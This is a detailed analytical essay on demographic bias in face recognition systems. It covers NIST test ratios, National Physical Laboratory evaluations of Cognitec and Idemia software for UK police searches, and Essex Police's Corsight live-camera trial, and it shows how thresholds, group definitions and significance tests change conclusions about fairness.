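Measured bias depends heavily on the choice of reference group. NIST's regional ratios all use Eastern Europe as the denominator, which suits algorithms that do best with Eastern Europeans, such as innovatrics_011. But mt_003 does best with Chinese people. Its average rates for Kenya and Poland are fairly close, while its average rate for Indians is 26 times its rate for Chinese people. A table with only the Kenya-to-Poland ratio would miss that gap, which is its largest between countries.

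Over all 60 cells, mt_003 has a larger worst-to-best ratio than innovatrics_011, largely because its lowest false match rate is only about 1 in 76,000, for Chinese men aged 20 to 35. Its highest rate, about 1 in 150 for Indian women over 65, is less than half the highest rate of innovatrics_011. For women born outside Poland, mt_003 has the lower rate in all 25 combinations of country and age, but it has the higher rate in all ten groups of Poles. A border authority with few Polish travellers might reasonably prefer mt_003, as long as the algorithm did not reject too many genuine travellers at that threshold.

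Grother still showed the rates for both algorithms in a talk in June 2026. In September, Singal (2026) reported in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that the leading algorithms had changed in NIST's latest one-to-one results but that demographic differences remained. This is compatible with the progress reported in 2022, because the differences could have shrunk without disappearing.

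### Large ratios between small rates

The Security Industry Association objects that ratios make small problems look large. It cites an algorithm whose FMR on arrest photographs was 0.1% for Black women, 0.025% for Black men and, by implication, 0.01% for White men. The rate for Black women was ten times the rate for White men, but the difference was 0.09 percentage points. Of 116 algorithms that NIST tested on arrest photographs, only four had an FMR above 1% for any sex or racial group. The association adds that, outside Somalia, nearly all comparisons between people from the 24 countries gave rates below 1%.

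The objection is sound for a one-to-one check where impostors are rare. A pharmacy that uses face recognition to confirm who collected a prescription will see few people trying to pass as someone else, so a tenfold gap in FMR might make no difference for years. But the low absolute rates are averages. For innovatrics_011, the highest rate is 0.14% when people are grouped by country and 1.4% when they are grouped by country, sex and age, so a tester can make the worst rate look smaller by using broader groups.

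NIST's reply concerns searches, where even a small FMR can produce false matches if the database is large. The next table applies the association's figures to databases of different sizes. It assumes that comparisons are independent and that everyone in the database belongs to the same group as the person searched for.

| People in the database | FPIR, White men | FPIR, Black women | Difference in points | Ratio |
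|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.09 | 10 |
| 250 | 2.5% | 22% | 20 | 9.0 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | 54 | 6.6 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 100% | 37 | 1.6 |

The association gives the 250 passengers on a flight as an example of a database small enough to limit false positives. At these rates, more than a fifth of searches for a Black woman who was not on the passenger list would still return a false match. The true figure would be lower, because few flights carry only Black women and because an operator would normally choose a stricter threshold for searches. Even so, a difference of 0.09 percentage points in a one-to-one test doesn't guarantee a small difference in a search.

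The ratio alone is just as misleading. It falls from 10 to 1.6 as the database grows only because most searches for White men then return a false positive too, so the fall does not show progress towards equality.

The number of false alarms also depends on the number of searches. In another of NIST's examples, a casino checks 10,000 visitors a day against photographs of 500 known cheats. It can expect five false alarms a day if the FMR is one in a million, but nearly 500 if the rate is 100 times higher, the kind of gap that the 2019 study found between countries. NIST also cites a real case, in which the US Federal Trade Commission found that a face recognition system in Rite Aid pharmacies had produced thousands of false matches.

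Some search algorithms do not follow the pattern in the table. In 2019, Grother and colleagues could not detect demographic differences in false positives for search algorithms from six developers, including Idemia and NEC, and these algorithms' FPIR barely rose with database size. The association presents this result as proof that bias is not inherent in face recognition. That is a fair conclusion about false positives in searches, but the result does not cover false non-matches or one-to-one checks.

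NIST now tests searches separately, with four regions of birth and two sexes but no age bands. Its test database holds about 94,000 East Asian women, 28,000 Eastern European women and 11,000 West African women. In one of its examples, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) is 200 times higher for East Asian women than for Eastern European women. In another, it is 19 times higher for West African women than for Eastern European women. The first gap is about ten times larger, largely because the database holds far more East Asian women, so a search for one has more chances to return a false match. NIST estimates the underlying false match rate (FMR) by dividing each group's FPIR by the group's numbers in the database. By that estimate, the FMR is about 60 times higher for East Asian women, and about 50 times higher for West African women, than for Eastern European women.

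NIST advises operators to set the threshold for the group with the highest false match rate. This also keeps every other group at or below the intended rate, but it causes more missed matches, and it works only if the test has identified the right group. With innovatrics_011, an operator who compared only countries would set the threshold for Kenyans. If the ratios between groups stayed the same at that stricter threshold, Nigerian women over 65 would still have about ten times the intended rate of false matches.

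## A British police search tool tested on 401 people

British police look for suspects by searching custody photographs in the Police National Database, which forces across the UK share. In October 2025 the National Physical Laboratory reported to the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, on a test of the Cognitec software that runs these searches. The test included only 401 people, whereas NIST had millions of photographs. Sorting the 401 people by ethnicity and sex together still changed which groups the software seemed to work poorly for.

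The photographs came from a dataset that London's Metropolitan Police had collected in 2022 to test a different product, NEC's NeoFace. The volunteers were actors and extras from agencies, plus teenagers from the Police Cadets, and they stated their own ethnicity and gender. The 3,914 photographs included custody-style portraits, selfies, and phone pictures like those an officer might take in the street. Lighting and backgrounds varied, but most of the pictures were sharp and well posed.

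The testers ran one non-mated search with each photograph, after removing that volunteer's own reference image from the database. The database held about 180,000 real custody photographs, with roughly 30,000 for each combination of three ethnic groups and two sexes. Because these six groups were roughly equal in size, the database's demographic make-up cannot explain a gap in results between them.

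### False positives by sex, by ethnicity and by both

The table gives the false positive identification rate (FPIR) at a threshold of 0.8, with the number of volunteers in brackets. The bottom row includes the 24 people of mixed or other ethnicity.

| FPIR | Women | Men | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 3.0% (53) | 5.3% (45) | 4.0% |
| Black | 9.9% (60) | 0.4% (51) | 5.5% |
| White | 0.1% (82) | 0.0% (86) | 0.04% |
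| Everyone | 3.8% (203) | 1.5% (198) | 2.7% |

Women had two and a half times as many false positives as men. Black people fared worst, Asian people somewhat better, and White people had almost no false positives. But when the results are split by both sex and ethnicity, Asian men fared worse than both Asian women and Black men, although the separate figures for sex and ethnicity would lead a reader to expect the opposite.

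The overall sex gap comes entirely from the Black volunteers. Black women were 30% of the women but had about three-quarters of the women's false positives. The gap reverses when the Black volunteers and the small mixed and other group are excluded, with a false positive rate of about 1.8% for men and 1.2% for women.

The 5.5% rate for Black people doesn't describe either sex well, because it averages the highest rate in the table, for Black women, with one of the lowest, for Black men. Black women's rate was 6.9 points above Asian women's and Black men's was 4.9 points below Asian men's, but these differences mostly cancel, leaving an overall gap of 1.5 points between Black and Asian people. This cancellation is a partial version of the fairness gerrymandering that Kearns and colleagues described. Simpson's paradox plays no part, since both groups were 54% women.

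One of the two reversals is better supported than the other. The National Physical Laboratory found no significant difference between Asian women and Asian men (p = 0.34, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about a third of the time). It did not compare Black with Asian people separately for each sex, but its figures imply a gap of about 2.5 standard errors among women and about 2.2 among men. Gaps of that size would usually count as significant, but comparisons chosen after seeing the results need stronger evidence.

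### The threshold decides who fares worst

The ranking also depends on the threshold. At 0.90 there were no false positives at all. Below that, the rates were:

| FPIR at threshold | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 0.0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
| Asian men | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| Black women | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
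| White women | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |
| **Worst minus best, in points** | 1.2 | 9.9 | 36.9 | 63.2 |
| **Worst-to-best ratio** | infinite | infinite | 24 | 8.5 |

Asian men do worse than Asian women at the two stricter thresholds and better at the two looser ones, so the reversal between them depends on the threshold. The reversal between Black and Asian men is more consistent, since Black men have the lower rate at all four thresholds. Black women do worst at every threshold.

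At a loose threshold, more than seven in ten searches for a Black woman who was not in the database returned someone else. Someone could still describe the software as fairer at that threshold by citing the ratio, which falls from infinity to 8.5.

At 0.90, where false positives had disappeared, the groups differed in how often the software found people who were in the database:

| TPIR at threshold | 0.80 | 0.90 | Fall in points |
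|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 99.2% | 96.9% | 2.3 |
| Asian men | 99.6% | 99.0% | 0.6 |
| Black women | 99.4% | 90.1% | 9.3 |
| Black men | 98.9% | 83.0% | 15.9 |
| White women | 98.6% | 92.1% | 6.5 |
| White men | 98.8% | 90.5% | 8.3 |

At a threshold of 0.80, the software serves Black women worst, because of false positives. At 0.90 it serves Black men worst, missing 17% of them compared with 1% of Asian men. Raising the threshold to reduce false positives for Black women therefore increases missed matches most for Black men. A table that combined the two groups as "Black" would show higher rates of both errors than for White people, but would hide that false positives mainly affect Black women and missed matches mainly affect Black men.

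One possible explanation is that Black women scored higher than Black men on both mated and non-mated pairs. A similar shift in scores could account for NIST's results on arrest photographs. A shift could also explain why Asian people had more false positives than White people but fewer misses. It does not explain why Black men had more of both errors than White men, with slightly more false positives at 0.80 and nearly twice as many misses at 0.90.

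### How much 401 people can show

The 9.9% rate for Black women has a standard error of 2.6 points, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 5% to 15%. The 60 women supplied nearly 600 searches, which would give a standard error of only 1.2 points if the searches were independent. The larger published figure implies that false positives were concentrated among particular women, and that the 600 searches gave only as much information as about 130 independent ones.

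The rate for White people is much less certain relative to its size. The laboratory's figure of 0.04% has a standard error of 0.04%, which is what the formula gives when one person accounts for every error. The figure probably represents one false positive in about 1,640 searches for White people. The rate for Black people is about 140 times as high, but a second false positive in the White group could have halved that ratio.

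The ratio of Black women's false positive rate to White men's is infinite, because none of the 86 White men had a false positive. By the rule of three, White men's true rate could be as high as 0.4% if all their searches were independent, or 3.5% if each man counts only once. The true ratio could be as low as 28 under the first assumption or 3 under the second, before allowing for uncertainty in Black women's rate. The difference between the two rates, 9.9 percentage points, is a more useful summary.

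FPIR was also higher for younger people, at 5.2% for those aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those aged 42 and over. The laboratory published the ages of the volunteers as a group but not separately for Black women or Asian men, so differences in age might account for part of the gaps. They are unlikely to account for most of the gap for Black women, because if only age mattered, even a group entirely in their twenties would have a rate of about 5.2%, roughly half the rate for Black women.

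This sample is large enough to show that results need to be broken down by sex and ethnicity together. Splitting each of the six cells into the four age bands would settle the question in a larger test, but here it would leave about 16 people in each of 24 cells. If people in a cell varied as much as the Black women did, the cell's standard error would be about 5 points, which is too large for adding age to be useful.

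The laboratory did not correct for multiple comparisons and wrote that such methods "were not needed". It made six main comparisons of FPIR: by sex, by ethnicity, by age, and between women and men within each of three ethnic groups. After Holm's correction for those six, the differences by ethnicity, by age, and between Black women and Black men would remain significant, but the overall sex gap (p = 0.025) would not. Sex is the best-known grouping, but it gives the weakest of these four results because it averages a large gap among Black people with small gaps in the other ethnic groups.

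### Another algorithm on the same faces

The Home Office has chosen software from Idemia for its new matching service. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) used the same volunteers, photographs and balanced database, so the two algorithms faced almost identical tests. Their scores use different scales, and an Idemia threshold of 2010 has no direct Cognitec equivalent. A better basis for comparison is the overall FPIR:

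| FPIR | Cognitec at 0.8 | Idemia at 2212 | Idemia at 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.7% | 2.0% | 5.0% |
| Women | 3.8% | 2.3% | 5.7% |
| Men | 1.5% | 1.7% | 4.2% |
| Asian women | 3.0% | 2.1% | 5.9% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 2.8% | 6.7% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 3.8% | 9.1% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| White women | 0.1% | 1.1% | 3.2% |
| White men | 0.0% | 1.9% | 3.8% |

Idemia's false positive rate varies less between demographic groups than Cognitec's. Its worst and best groups are 3.0 percentage points apart, with an overall rate of 2.0%, while Cognitec's are 9.9 points apart, with an overall rate of 2.7%. Black women still have the most false positives with Idemia's software.

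The overall sex gap again misrepresents most of the groups. At 2010, the false positive rate is 5.7% for women and 4.2% for men, yet Asian women and White women both have slightly lower rates than the men of their own group. Neither of those differences is distinguishable from chance. The higher overall rate for women again comes from the large gap between Black women and Black men.

Among Black people, the two algorithms differed in which sex they missed more often. At a very strict threshold of 7727, Idemia's software found 95.3% of Black men and 90.2% of Black women, while Cognitec's software, at a threshold of 0.9, found a higher share of Black women than Black men. Both algorithms used the same photographs, so poor pictures of one sex cannot by themselves explain which sex each algorithm missed more often.

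Idemia's best result was better than any of these, with no errors on the 3,513 mated and 3,914 non-mated searches at thresholds from 3052 to 3981. At those thresholds, no way of grouping people could show a gap in error rates. The lowest score for two photographs of the same person was 3981, and the highest for two different people was 3051.

That is strong evidence of high accuracy on good photographs. It is weaker evidence of equal accuracy for small groups. With no errors among 60 Black women, the true FPIR could still be as high as 0.5% if their searches were independent, or 5% if each woman counts only once. Each end of the error-free range also depends on a single comparison that the testers identified after seeing all the scores. The National Physical Laboratory notes that scores change with image quality, so an operator may have to adjust the threshold for other kinds of photograph.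 For example, a blurred still from a security camera could easily score lower than even the lowest-scoring clear selfie.

### "Not significant" as a test of fairness

The Idemia report calls a system equitable if any one of three conditions holds:

1. Error rates do not vary between groups.
2. The variation is not statistically significant.
3. The variation makes no practical difference to the people concerned.

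The second condition treats a non-significant result as if it showed there was no gap, but such a result can also mean that the test had too few people to detect one. The condition is therefore easiest to meet for the smallest groups. With half as many volunteers and the same error rates, the p-value for Cognitec's overall sex gap would have risen from 0.025 to about 0.12, and the software would have passed. With a quarter as many, even the gap between 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men would probably have been non-significant.

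A significance cutoff can also lead to opposite conclusions from nearly the same evidence. At a threshold of 0.9, Cognitec's software found 90.1% of Black women and 83.0% of Black men, a difference with a p-value of 0.051. The true difference could be anything from roughly zero to 14 points, but a slightly lower p-value would have made the measured gap significant.

Idemia's results at 2010 show how the choice of groups changes the verdict:

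| Partition | p-value | Significant at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.22 | No |
| Ethnicity | 0.088 | No |
| Ethnicity by sex | 0.068 | No |
| Age | 0.017 | Yes |

For the crossed groups, whether a difference is statistically significant also depends on the test used. In the Cognitec test, the laboratory compared women with men separately in each ethnic group. For Idemia's false positives, it ran a single test of whether all six groups had the same rate, which gave the p-value of 0.068. The separate comparison can also be made from the published standard errors. The difference between Black women and Black men is 5.5 percentage points with a standard error of about 2.5, which gives a p-value of about 0.03. Idemia's software would therefore have had a significant sex gap among Black people under the procedure used for Cognitec.

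A single test of all six cells is a legitimate way to avoid mistaking chance differences for real ones, and the separate result would not be significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. But a buyer who compares the two reports' lists of significant differences is partly comparing their statistical procedures.

A sounder method is an equivalence test, which requires evidence that a gap is small. The tester first sets a tolerance, such as 2 percentage points, and the system passes only if the whole confidence interval for the gap, by convention a 90% interval, lies within it. Smaller tests give wider intervals, which makes it harder to pass. For Idemia at 2010, the interval for the difference between women and men runs from men having 0.5 points more false positives to women having 3.5 points more. The software would fail because 401 people were too few to show that the gap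 was under 2 points, although the test did not prove it biased.

The other two conditions also have weaknesses. Almost any software can meet the first for false positives if the operator sets a high enough threshold, as Cognitec's did at 0.9. The software then misses more people, and more in some groups than others. The National Physical Laboratory reasons that a miss has little effect on the person in the probe photograph, because the police treat that person as absent from the database. This is reasonable for suspects but less so for missing people and the dead, whom police also use these searches to identify.

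The distinction became important when the Home Office defended its response to the Cognitec results. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the Home Office said it had tested and bought a new algorithm with "no statistically significant" bias. Whether this is true depends on the threshold and on how people are grouped. It is true of Idemia's false positives at the thresholds where 1%, 2% or 3% of non-mated searches returned somebody, and in the range where there were no errors. But the laboratory found significant differences in false positives by age at a threshold of 2010, and in missed matches by sex and by ethnicity at 7727, although an operator would have little reason to set the threshold that high for photographs like these.

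### From the test database to the real one

Because a false positive mainly affects people in the database, the National Physical Laboratory also counted who came back as the top candidate in non-mated searches. It then reweighted the results to estimate what would happen if the people police searched for had the same mix of ethnicity and sex as those arrested:

| Group | Share of arrests | Top candidates, no threshold | Top candidates, threshold 0.7 |
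|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 0.7% | 4% | 4% |
| Asian men | 7.2% | 19% | 27% |
| Black women | 1.0% | 4% | 9% |
| Black men | 8.6% | 10% | 16% |
| White women | 13.3% | 16% | 14% |
| White men | 69.2% | 47% | 29% |

When each group was searched for equally often, Black women made up 37% of the top candidates at this threshold and White men 4%. When searches were in proportion to arrests, White men were the largest group among the people wrongly returned. The laboratory concludes that who the police search for can matter more than the algorithm's bias. But White men's share of the wrong candidates was still less than half their share of the searches, while Black women's share of the wrong candidates was nine times their share of the searches.

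Part of that contrast comes from the balanced test database, in which one photograph in six showed a Black woman. The real database almost certainly has a different mix. It is also about a hundred times larger, with over 16.5 million facial records according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. If its mix matched that of the arrests, it would hold five to six times as many Black women as the test database and about 380 times as many White men.

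This could shrink the measured gap, expressed as a ratio, without any change to the software. Suppose White men's true FPIR in the test was 0.02%, too low to detect in a sample of 86 men. If false positives came only from people of the same group, and each comparison had an independent chance of producing one, the larger database would raise the rate to about 7% for White men and 44% for Black women. The ratio between the two rates would fall from about 500 to 6, while the difference would grow from 10 to 37 percentage points. Cognitec's scores may not follow this simple model, so these numbers only illustrate how much results from a balanced database can differ from results in actual use.

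Image quality also differs. In an earlier audit, *Audit and Assurance Review of the use of the Facial Search functionality*, Scotland's police inspectorate, HMICS, declined to call the tool "facial recognition" because the database's images were too low in resolution. The effect on the gaps is hard to predict, since poor photographs can lower mated scores more for some groups than for others.

### The dispute over the threshold

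Police leaders knew about the bias for more than a year before the public did. DESIblitz reports that they learned of it in September 2024 from a review the Home Office had commissioned from the National Physical Laboratory. Citing police documents, Liberty Investigates reports in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that a stricter threshold reduced the bias, but that forces complained it gave them fewer potential suspects and got the change reversed.

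The forces had reason to complain that a higher threshold returns fewer potential suspects, but the number of correct ones does not necessarily fall in proportion. On the test photographs, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 cut the FPIR for Black women from 9.9% to 1.2%, while the share of people correctly found fell only from 99.0% to 97.4%. Raising it to 0.90 removed the remaining false positives but lowered the share found to 91.9%. With real crime-scene images, police would probably lose more correct matches at each step, because poor photographs tend to score lower even against the right person. To judge the trade-off, police would need to count correct and false candidates from their own images, by group, at each threshold.

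The test results became public in December 2025. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, said it was disappointed that nobody had told it earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police. The APCC, which represents police and crime commissioners in England and Wales, called the bias "concerning". The Home Office's *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5* says that police have reissued their training and guidance, and that manual checks prevent the software's bias from influencing investigations. The Home Office also asked HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, to investigate.

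The laboratory's tests cover only what the software returns, so they are not evidence for or against the claim about manual checks. Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing* reports that Thames Valley Police told a man arrested after a facial recognition match that bias in the technology may have contributed to his arrest. The force denied racial profiling, saying that officers had assessed the images themselves. If they did, the manual check did not stop the error, but one case is not enough to tell how often this happens or to whom.

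HMICFRS published its findings in November 2026. CaraComp, a company that sells face comparison software, reports in *Facial recognition technology* (2026) that police made 291,341 of these searches in the year to March 2026 and that 74% returned at least one possible match. Inspectors found that officers sometimes relied too heavily on a match without enough other checks. Forces did not always record their use of the tool and had kept custody photographs they should have deleted.

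The 74% figure combines searches that found the right person with searches that returned only strangers, so it does not measure how often the software was right. Gaps in the records make it harder to separate the two, or to calculate error rates for any group. Earlier in November, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) had announced legislation and an independent watchdog for police use of the technology.

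CaraComp also reports the inspectors' finding that the algorithm is more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. This agrees with the Cognitec test, in which Black and Asian volunteers together had an FPIR of about 4.8% at a threshold of 0.8. But a watchdog that monitored only that combined rate could not tell whether a change had helped Black women, whose FPIR was 9.9%, or Black men, whose FPIR was 0.4%.

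## A live camera trial by Essex Police

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people walking past a camera with a watchlist of photographs of people the police want to find. Police in Essex, a county north-east of London, have used it since August 2024 with software from the Israeli company Corsight. Two studies published in March 2026 found that the software correctly recognised Black men more often than any other group. The force treated this as possible bias and stopped using the cameras for about seven months while it investigated this and a run of false alerts.

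### Two tests of one supplier's software

Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey of the University of Cambridge ran a street test in February 2025. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that 188 actors walked past marked police vans in Chelmsford while the cameras were in use. The researchers knew which people the software should find, so they could count the ones it missed, which is not possible in an ordinary deployment.

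The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) relied on recorded video of the same 401 volunteers as the laboratory's tests of database searches. They had walked past police cameras about ten times each in London and Cardiff in the summer of 2022. The watchlist held their portraits and about 180,000 custody photographs.

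At a threshold of 55, the setting Essex Police uses, the software found 89.3% of the laboratory's volunteers but only 50.7% of the people in the Cambridge trial, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. The laboratory's conditions were easier because the watchlist portraits were taken on the same day as the walks, the weather was sunny, and the volunteers were told not to look down at their phones.

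The Cambridge trial may also have used different software from the laboratory test. The laboratory tested a version called Apollo 4, but in the force's own review, *Equality impact assessment*, Detective Superintendent Stephen Jennings (2026) does not say which version the trial used.

### "Black people" or "Black men"

*Police force stops using facial recognition tech* (Stevens, 2026) reports that in the Cambridge trial, Black people were 31% more likely to be correctly identified than White people and 27% more likely than everyone else, and men were 14% more likely than women. Jennings puts the gap between Black and White people at about 10 in every 100, which doesn't quite match the 31% figure. If the software found about half of all participants, a 31% higher rate would mean it found about 14 more Black people than White people per 100, while 31% higher odds (the number found divided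 by the number missed) would mean about 7 more.

The laboratory published results for sex and ethnicity together, with the number of volunteers in brackets here:

| Correctly identified at threshold 55 | Women | Men | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 89.2% (53) | 92.4% (45) | 90.7% |
| Black | 87.8% (60) | 94.3% (51) | 90.8% |
| White | 88.8% (82) | 86.5% (86) | 87.6% |
| Everyone | 88.4% (203) | 90.3% (198) | 89.3% |

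By ethnicity alone, the software found Black people at the highest rate, just ahead of Asian people. But it found Black women slightly less often than other women, so the high rate is specific to Black men. The sex gap doesn't hold across ethnic groups either, since the software found White women more often than White men.

Black women's rank by detection rate depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 40, the software found 96.4% of Black women, a higher share than of Asian or White women. At 55, it found 87.8%, with a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, so the true rate for Black women could be above or below that of other women at either threshold.

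Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition*, a summary of both studies, says that the software recognised Black men best in each, but it gives no separate Cambridge figure for Black women. The results by ethnicity and by sex cannot supply one. Here are two invented sets of rates, both assuming that half of each ethnic group were women and that the published percentages compare rates, not odds:

| Correctly identified | Advantage shared by Black men and women | Advantage for Black men only |
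|---|---|---|
| Black men | 64% | 73% |
| Black women | 57% | 48% |
| Other men | 51% | 48% |
| Other women | 45% | 48% |
| **Black people compared with others** | 27% more likely | 27% more likely |
| **Men compared with women** | 14% more likely | 13% more likely |

Both sets reproduce the Cambridge results almost exactly. In the first, the software recognises Black women more often than men of other ethnicities. In the second, it recognises Black women as often as people of other ethnicities, and the whole sex gap comes from the results for Black men. The laboratory's results look more like the second set, but they come from a different test and perhaps a different version of the software.

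### Significant in one study but not in the other

The Cambridge researchers found a statistically significant difference by ethnicity and the laboratory did not, but both results could be correct. When software finds nearly everyone, the rates for different groups can't differ much. If scores follow a bell curve, a shift that raises one group's rate from 48% to 61% would raise a rate of 88% only to about 93%, a gap of about 5 points. The laboratory measured a gap of 3.2 points between Black and White people, with a margin of error of about 4 points either way, so its data are consistent with a real gap of 5 points.

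As with Idemia's software, the laboratory's conclusion about the crossed groups depends on its choice of test. A single test of all six groups gave a p-value of 0.15, well short of significance. But the gap between Black men and White men is 7.8 points, about three standard errors. Tested alone, that gap would be clearly significant, and it would be close to the 5% limit even after a Bonferroni correction for all 15 possible pairs.

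Part of the gap may come from when people took part. More Black volunteers came on 28 July, at Piccadilly Circus, than on any other date. The software found 93% of all volunteers that day, compared with 84% on 7 July in Oxford Street. This could make the software look better at finding Black people than it is. It would explain the gap between Black men and Black women only if the men and women had also tended to come on different days.

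ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025) record sensible advice from an independent committee that reviews data projects in Essex. It told the force not to ignore either study and to ask the two teams together why their results differed.

### When being recognised is the harm

White men would be the worst-served group in the laboratory's test if only errors were counted. But a man the police want to arrest benefits when the system misses him, unlike a traveller at a border gate.

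This is why Bland thought the result needed further investigation. He told Wilding and Booth that an offender passing the Essex cameras was more likely to be identified if they were Black. If the Cambridge percentages compare rates, and 100 Black and 100 White people on a watchlist walked past, the software would find about 61 of the Black people and 46 of the White people. Police could then arrest more Black people even if every alert were correct and both groups had done the same things.

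The complaint about the gap is that it leads police to enforce the law more strictly against one group than another. This doesn't imply that anyone wanted by a court has a right to be missed. The gap also affects victims, since someone harmed by a White offender is less likely to see that person caught.

Watchlists also include missing people at risk of harm, who usually benefit from being recognised. The same gap would then put a missing White boy at a disadvantage. Which group loses more therefore depends on who is on the list and why, but Essex Police does not routinely collect demographic data on its watchlists.

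The National Physical Laboratory gave more weight to false alerts than to missed identifications, because a false alert may lead an officer to stop someone who is not on the watchlist. It acknowledged that people on the watchlist might object to unequal recognition. Its approach is a reasonable way to protect passers-by, but it understates the importance of the Cambridge finding for people on the watchlist.

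The Cambridge researchers suggested lowering the threshold. In the laboratory's test, this narrowed the gap among men but produced many more false alerts for Black women:

| Threshold | Black men found | White men found | Gap in points | False alerts, Black women | False alerts, White women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 94.3% | 86.5% | 7.8 | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| 40 | 98.6% | 94.1% | 4.5 | 10.2% | 0.2% |

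These false alert rates are for a watchlist of 180,000. The laboratory expected about a hundredth as many false alerts with a list of 1,800, which is close to the size Essex uses. With the smaller list and a threshold of 40, the rate for Black women would be just above the limit of 1 in 1,000 that national police guidance suggests. At 45 or 50, it would be well below the limit. Lowering the threshold modestly might therefore be acceptable, but these estimates assume that the smaller list has the same demographic mix as the laboratory's, which was one-third Black.

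### Six false positives

Four of the six false positives in the Cambridge trial involved Black people, who made up 24% of the observations (536 of 2,251). Briefly's *UK cops suspend live facial recog as study finds racial bias* quotes the researchers as calling this "unlikely to be due to chance alone" but "suggestive rather than conclusive".

If each false positive independently had a 24% chance of involving a Black person, at least four of the six would involve a Black person about 3% of the time. At least three would do so 15% of the time, so a single case determines whether the result looks significant. The measured rate was about six times as high for Black people as for everyone else, but the true ratio could plausibly be from about 1 to 70. Six cases are too few to compare rates by sex and ethnicity together.

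The laboratory had the same difficulty at a threshold of 55, with seven false alerts from three people: a Black woman, a Black man and an Asian man. Its published rates imply that the Black woman accounted for five of the seven. At a threshold of 50, there were 21 false alerts from ten people, and the differences between groups became significant.

Essex Police concluded that neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identification, but the Cambridge researchers did report some, which they considered weak. The campaign group Liberty (2026) also erred when it responded to the pause by warning that members of the public would continue to be wrongly identified, because the main Cambridge finding concerned people whom the software identified correctly.

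### The pause and the return

The force has given two reasons for the pause. In its summary of the studies, it says it stopped after receiving the Cambridge report. Jennings also describes three false alerts between 18 and 26 August 2025, after which the force stopped using the cameras on the 26th. The public learned of the pause the following March from the data protection regulator, the ICO. Its *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) attributes the pause to "potential accuracy and bias risks", which covers both reasons.

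Corsight then changed the software so that the cameras ignore faces less than 60 pixels wide, up from 50, and the system rejects watchlist photographs in which the face is less than 100 pixels wide. The company also told the force that it had reduced the disparity in correct identifications. Neither study compared the software before and after this update, so neither shows whether it worked.

Essex Police says on its website that poor-quality photographs caused all four false alerts it has recorded since 2024, but Jennings's account of the last one doesn't support this. The photograph, a side view of a missing child, was more than twice the recommended file size, and the match scored 75.46. No false alert in the laboratory's test scored above 61. That test covered about 4,000 walks, while the force had scanned some 2.6 million faces, so rare high-scoring errors had far more chances to occur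 on the street.

The force kept its threshold at 55 on the advice of Paul Taylor, the Police Chief Scientific Adviser. He said that lowering it to 51 would find 1.7% more people but raise false alerts by 0.23%, which might not be worthwhile. The 0.23% figure matches the laboratory's results for a watchlist of 180,000 people. For a typical Essex watchlist of about 2,000, the increase would be roughly 90 times smaller, or about one extra false alert for every 39,000 faces, which weakens the case against a lower threshold.

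Campaigners saw the pause as proof that the force had started too soon. Big Brother Watch (2026) said it had warned almost a year earlier that the force had not checked the software's accuracy. Its criticism of the original checks has some basis. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* reports that experts fault the force's earlier equality assessment for relying on tests of other companies' algorithms, and that NIST holds no information supporting the accuracy figures Corsight cited. Jennings still lists the supplier's false match rates, which range from 0.05% for White women to 0.11% for Black women. Even if correct, these rates could not have shown a difference in how often the software recognises people who are on the list.

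The regulator told all police forces to test routinely for bias from the technology's design, its training data and the make-up of watchlists, according to Vibe 107.6's *Essex Police pauses use of live facial recognition cameras*.

Essex Police resumed deployments in April 2026. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* reports that, by Corsight's count, the cameras then scanned 353,000 faces without a false match. That result is encouraging about false alerts, but it cannot show whether the identification gap has closed, because nobody knows which people on the watchlist walked past undetected.

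Under the revised procedure from Essex Police (2026), the threshold should normally be at or above the value at which no bias is detected. A higher threshold makes false alerts rarer, but it can widen the gap between groups in correct identifications. In the laboratory's test, the gap between Black and White men was wider at a threshold of 55 than at 40. The force has also promised quarterly reviews of alerts and their outcomes by age, sex and ethnicity. These reviews can show whom the cameras found, but measuring whom they missed would require another trial with people known to be on the list.

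## Skin tone and facial features in place of race

The British tests grouped volunteers by the ethnicity they stated, but face recognition software receives only their photographs. Some researchers therefore group people by features that a camera or instrument can record, such as skin lightness or eyelid shape. These groups can reveal differences within a racial category and point to causes that engineers can fix. Their main weakness is measurement, because photographs record skin colour unreliably and someone has to choose the boundary between "light" and "dark".

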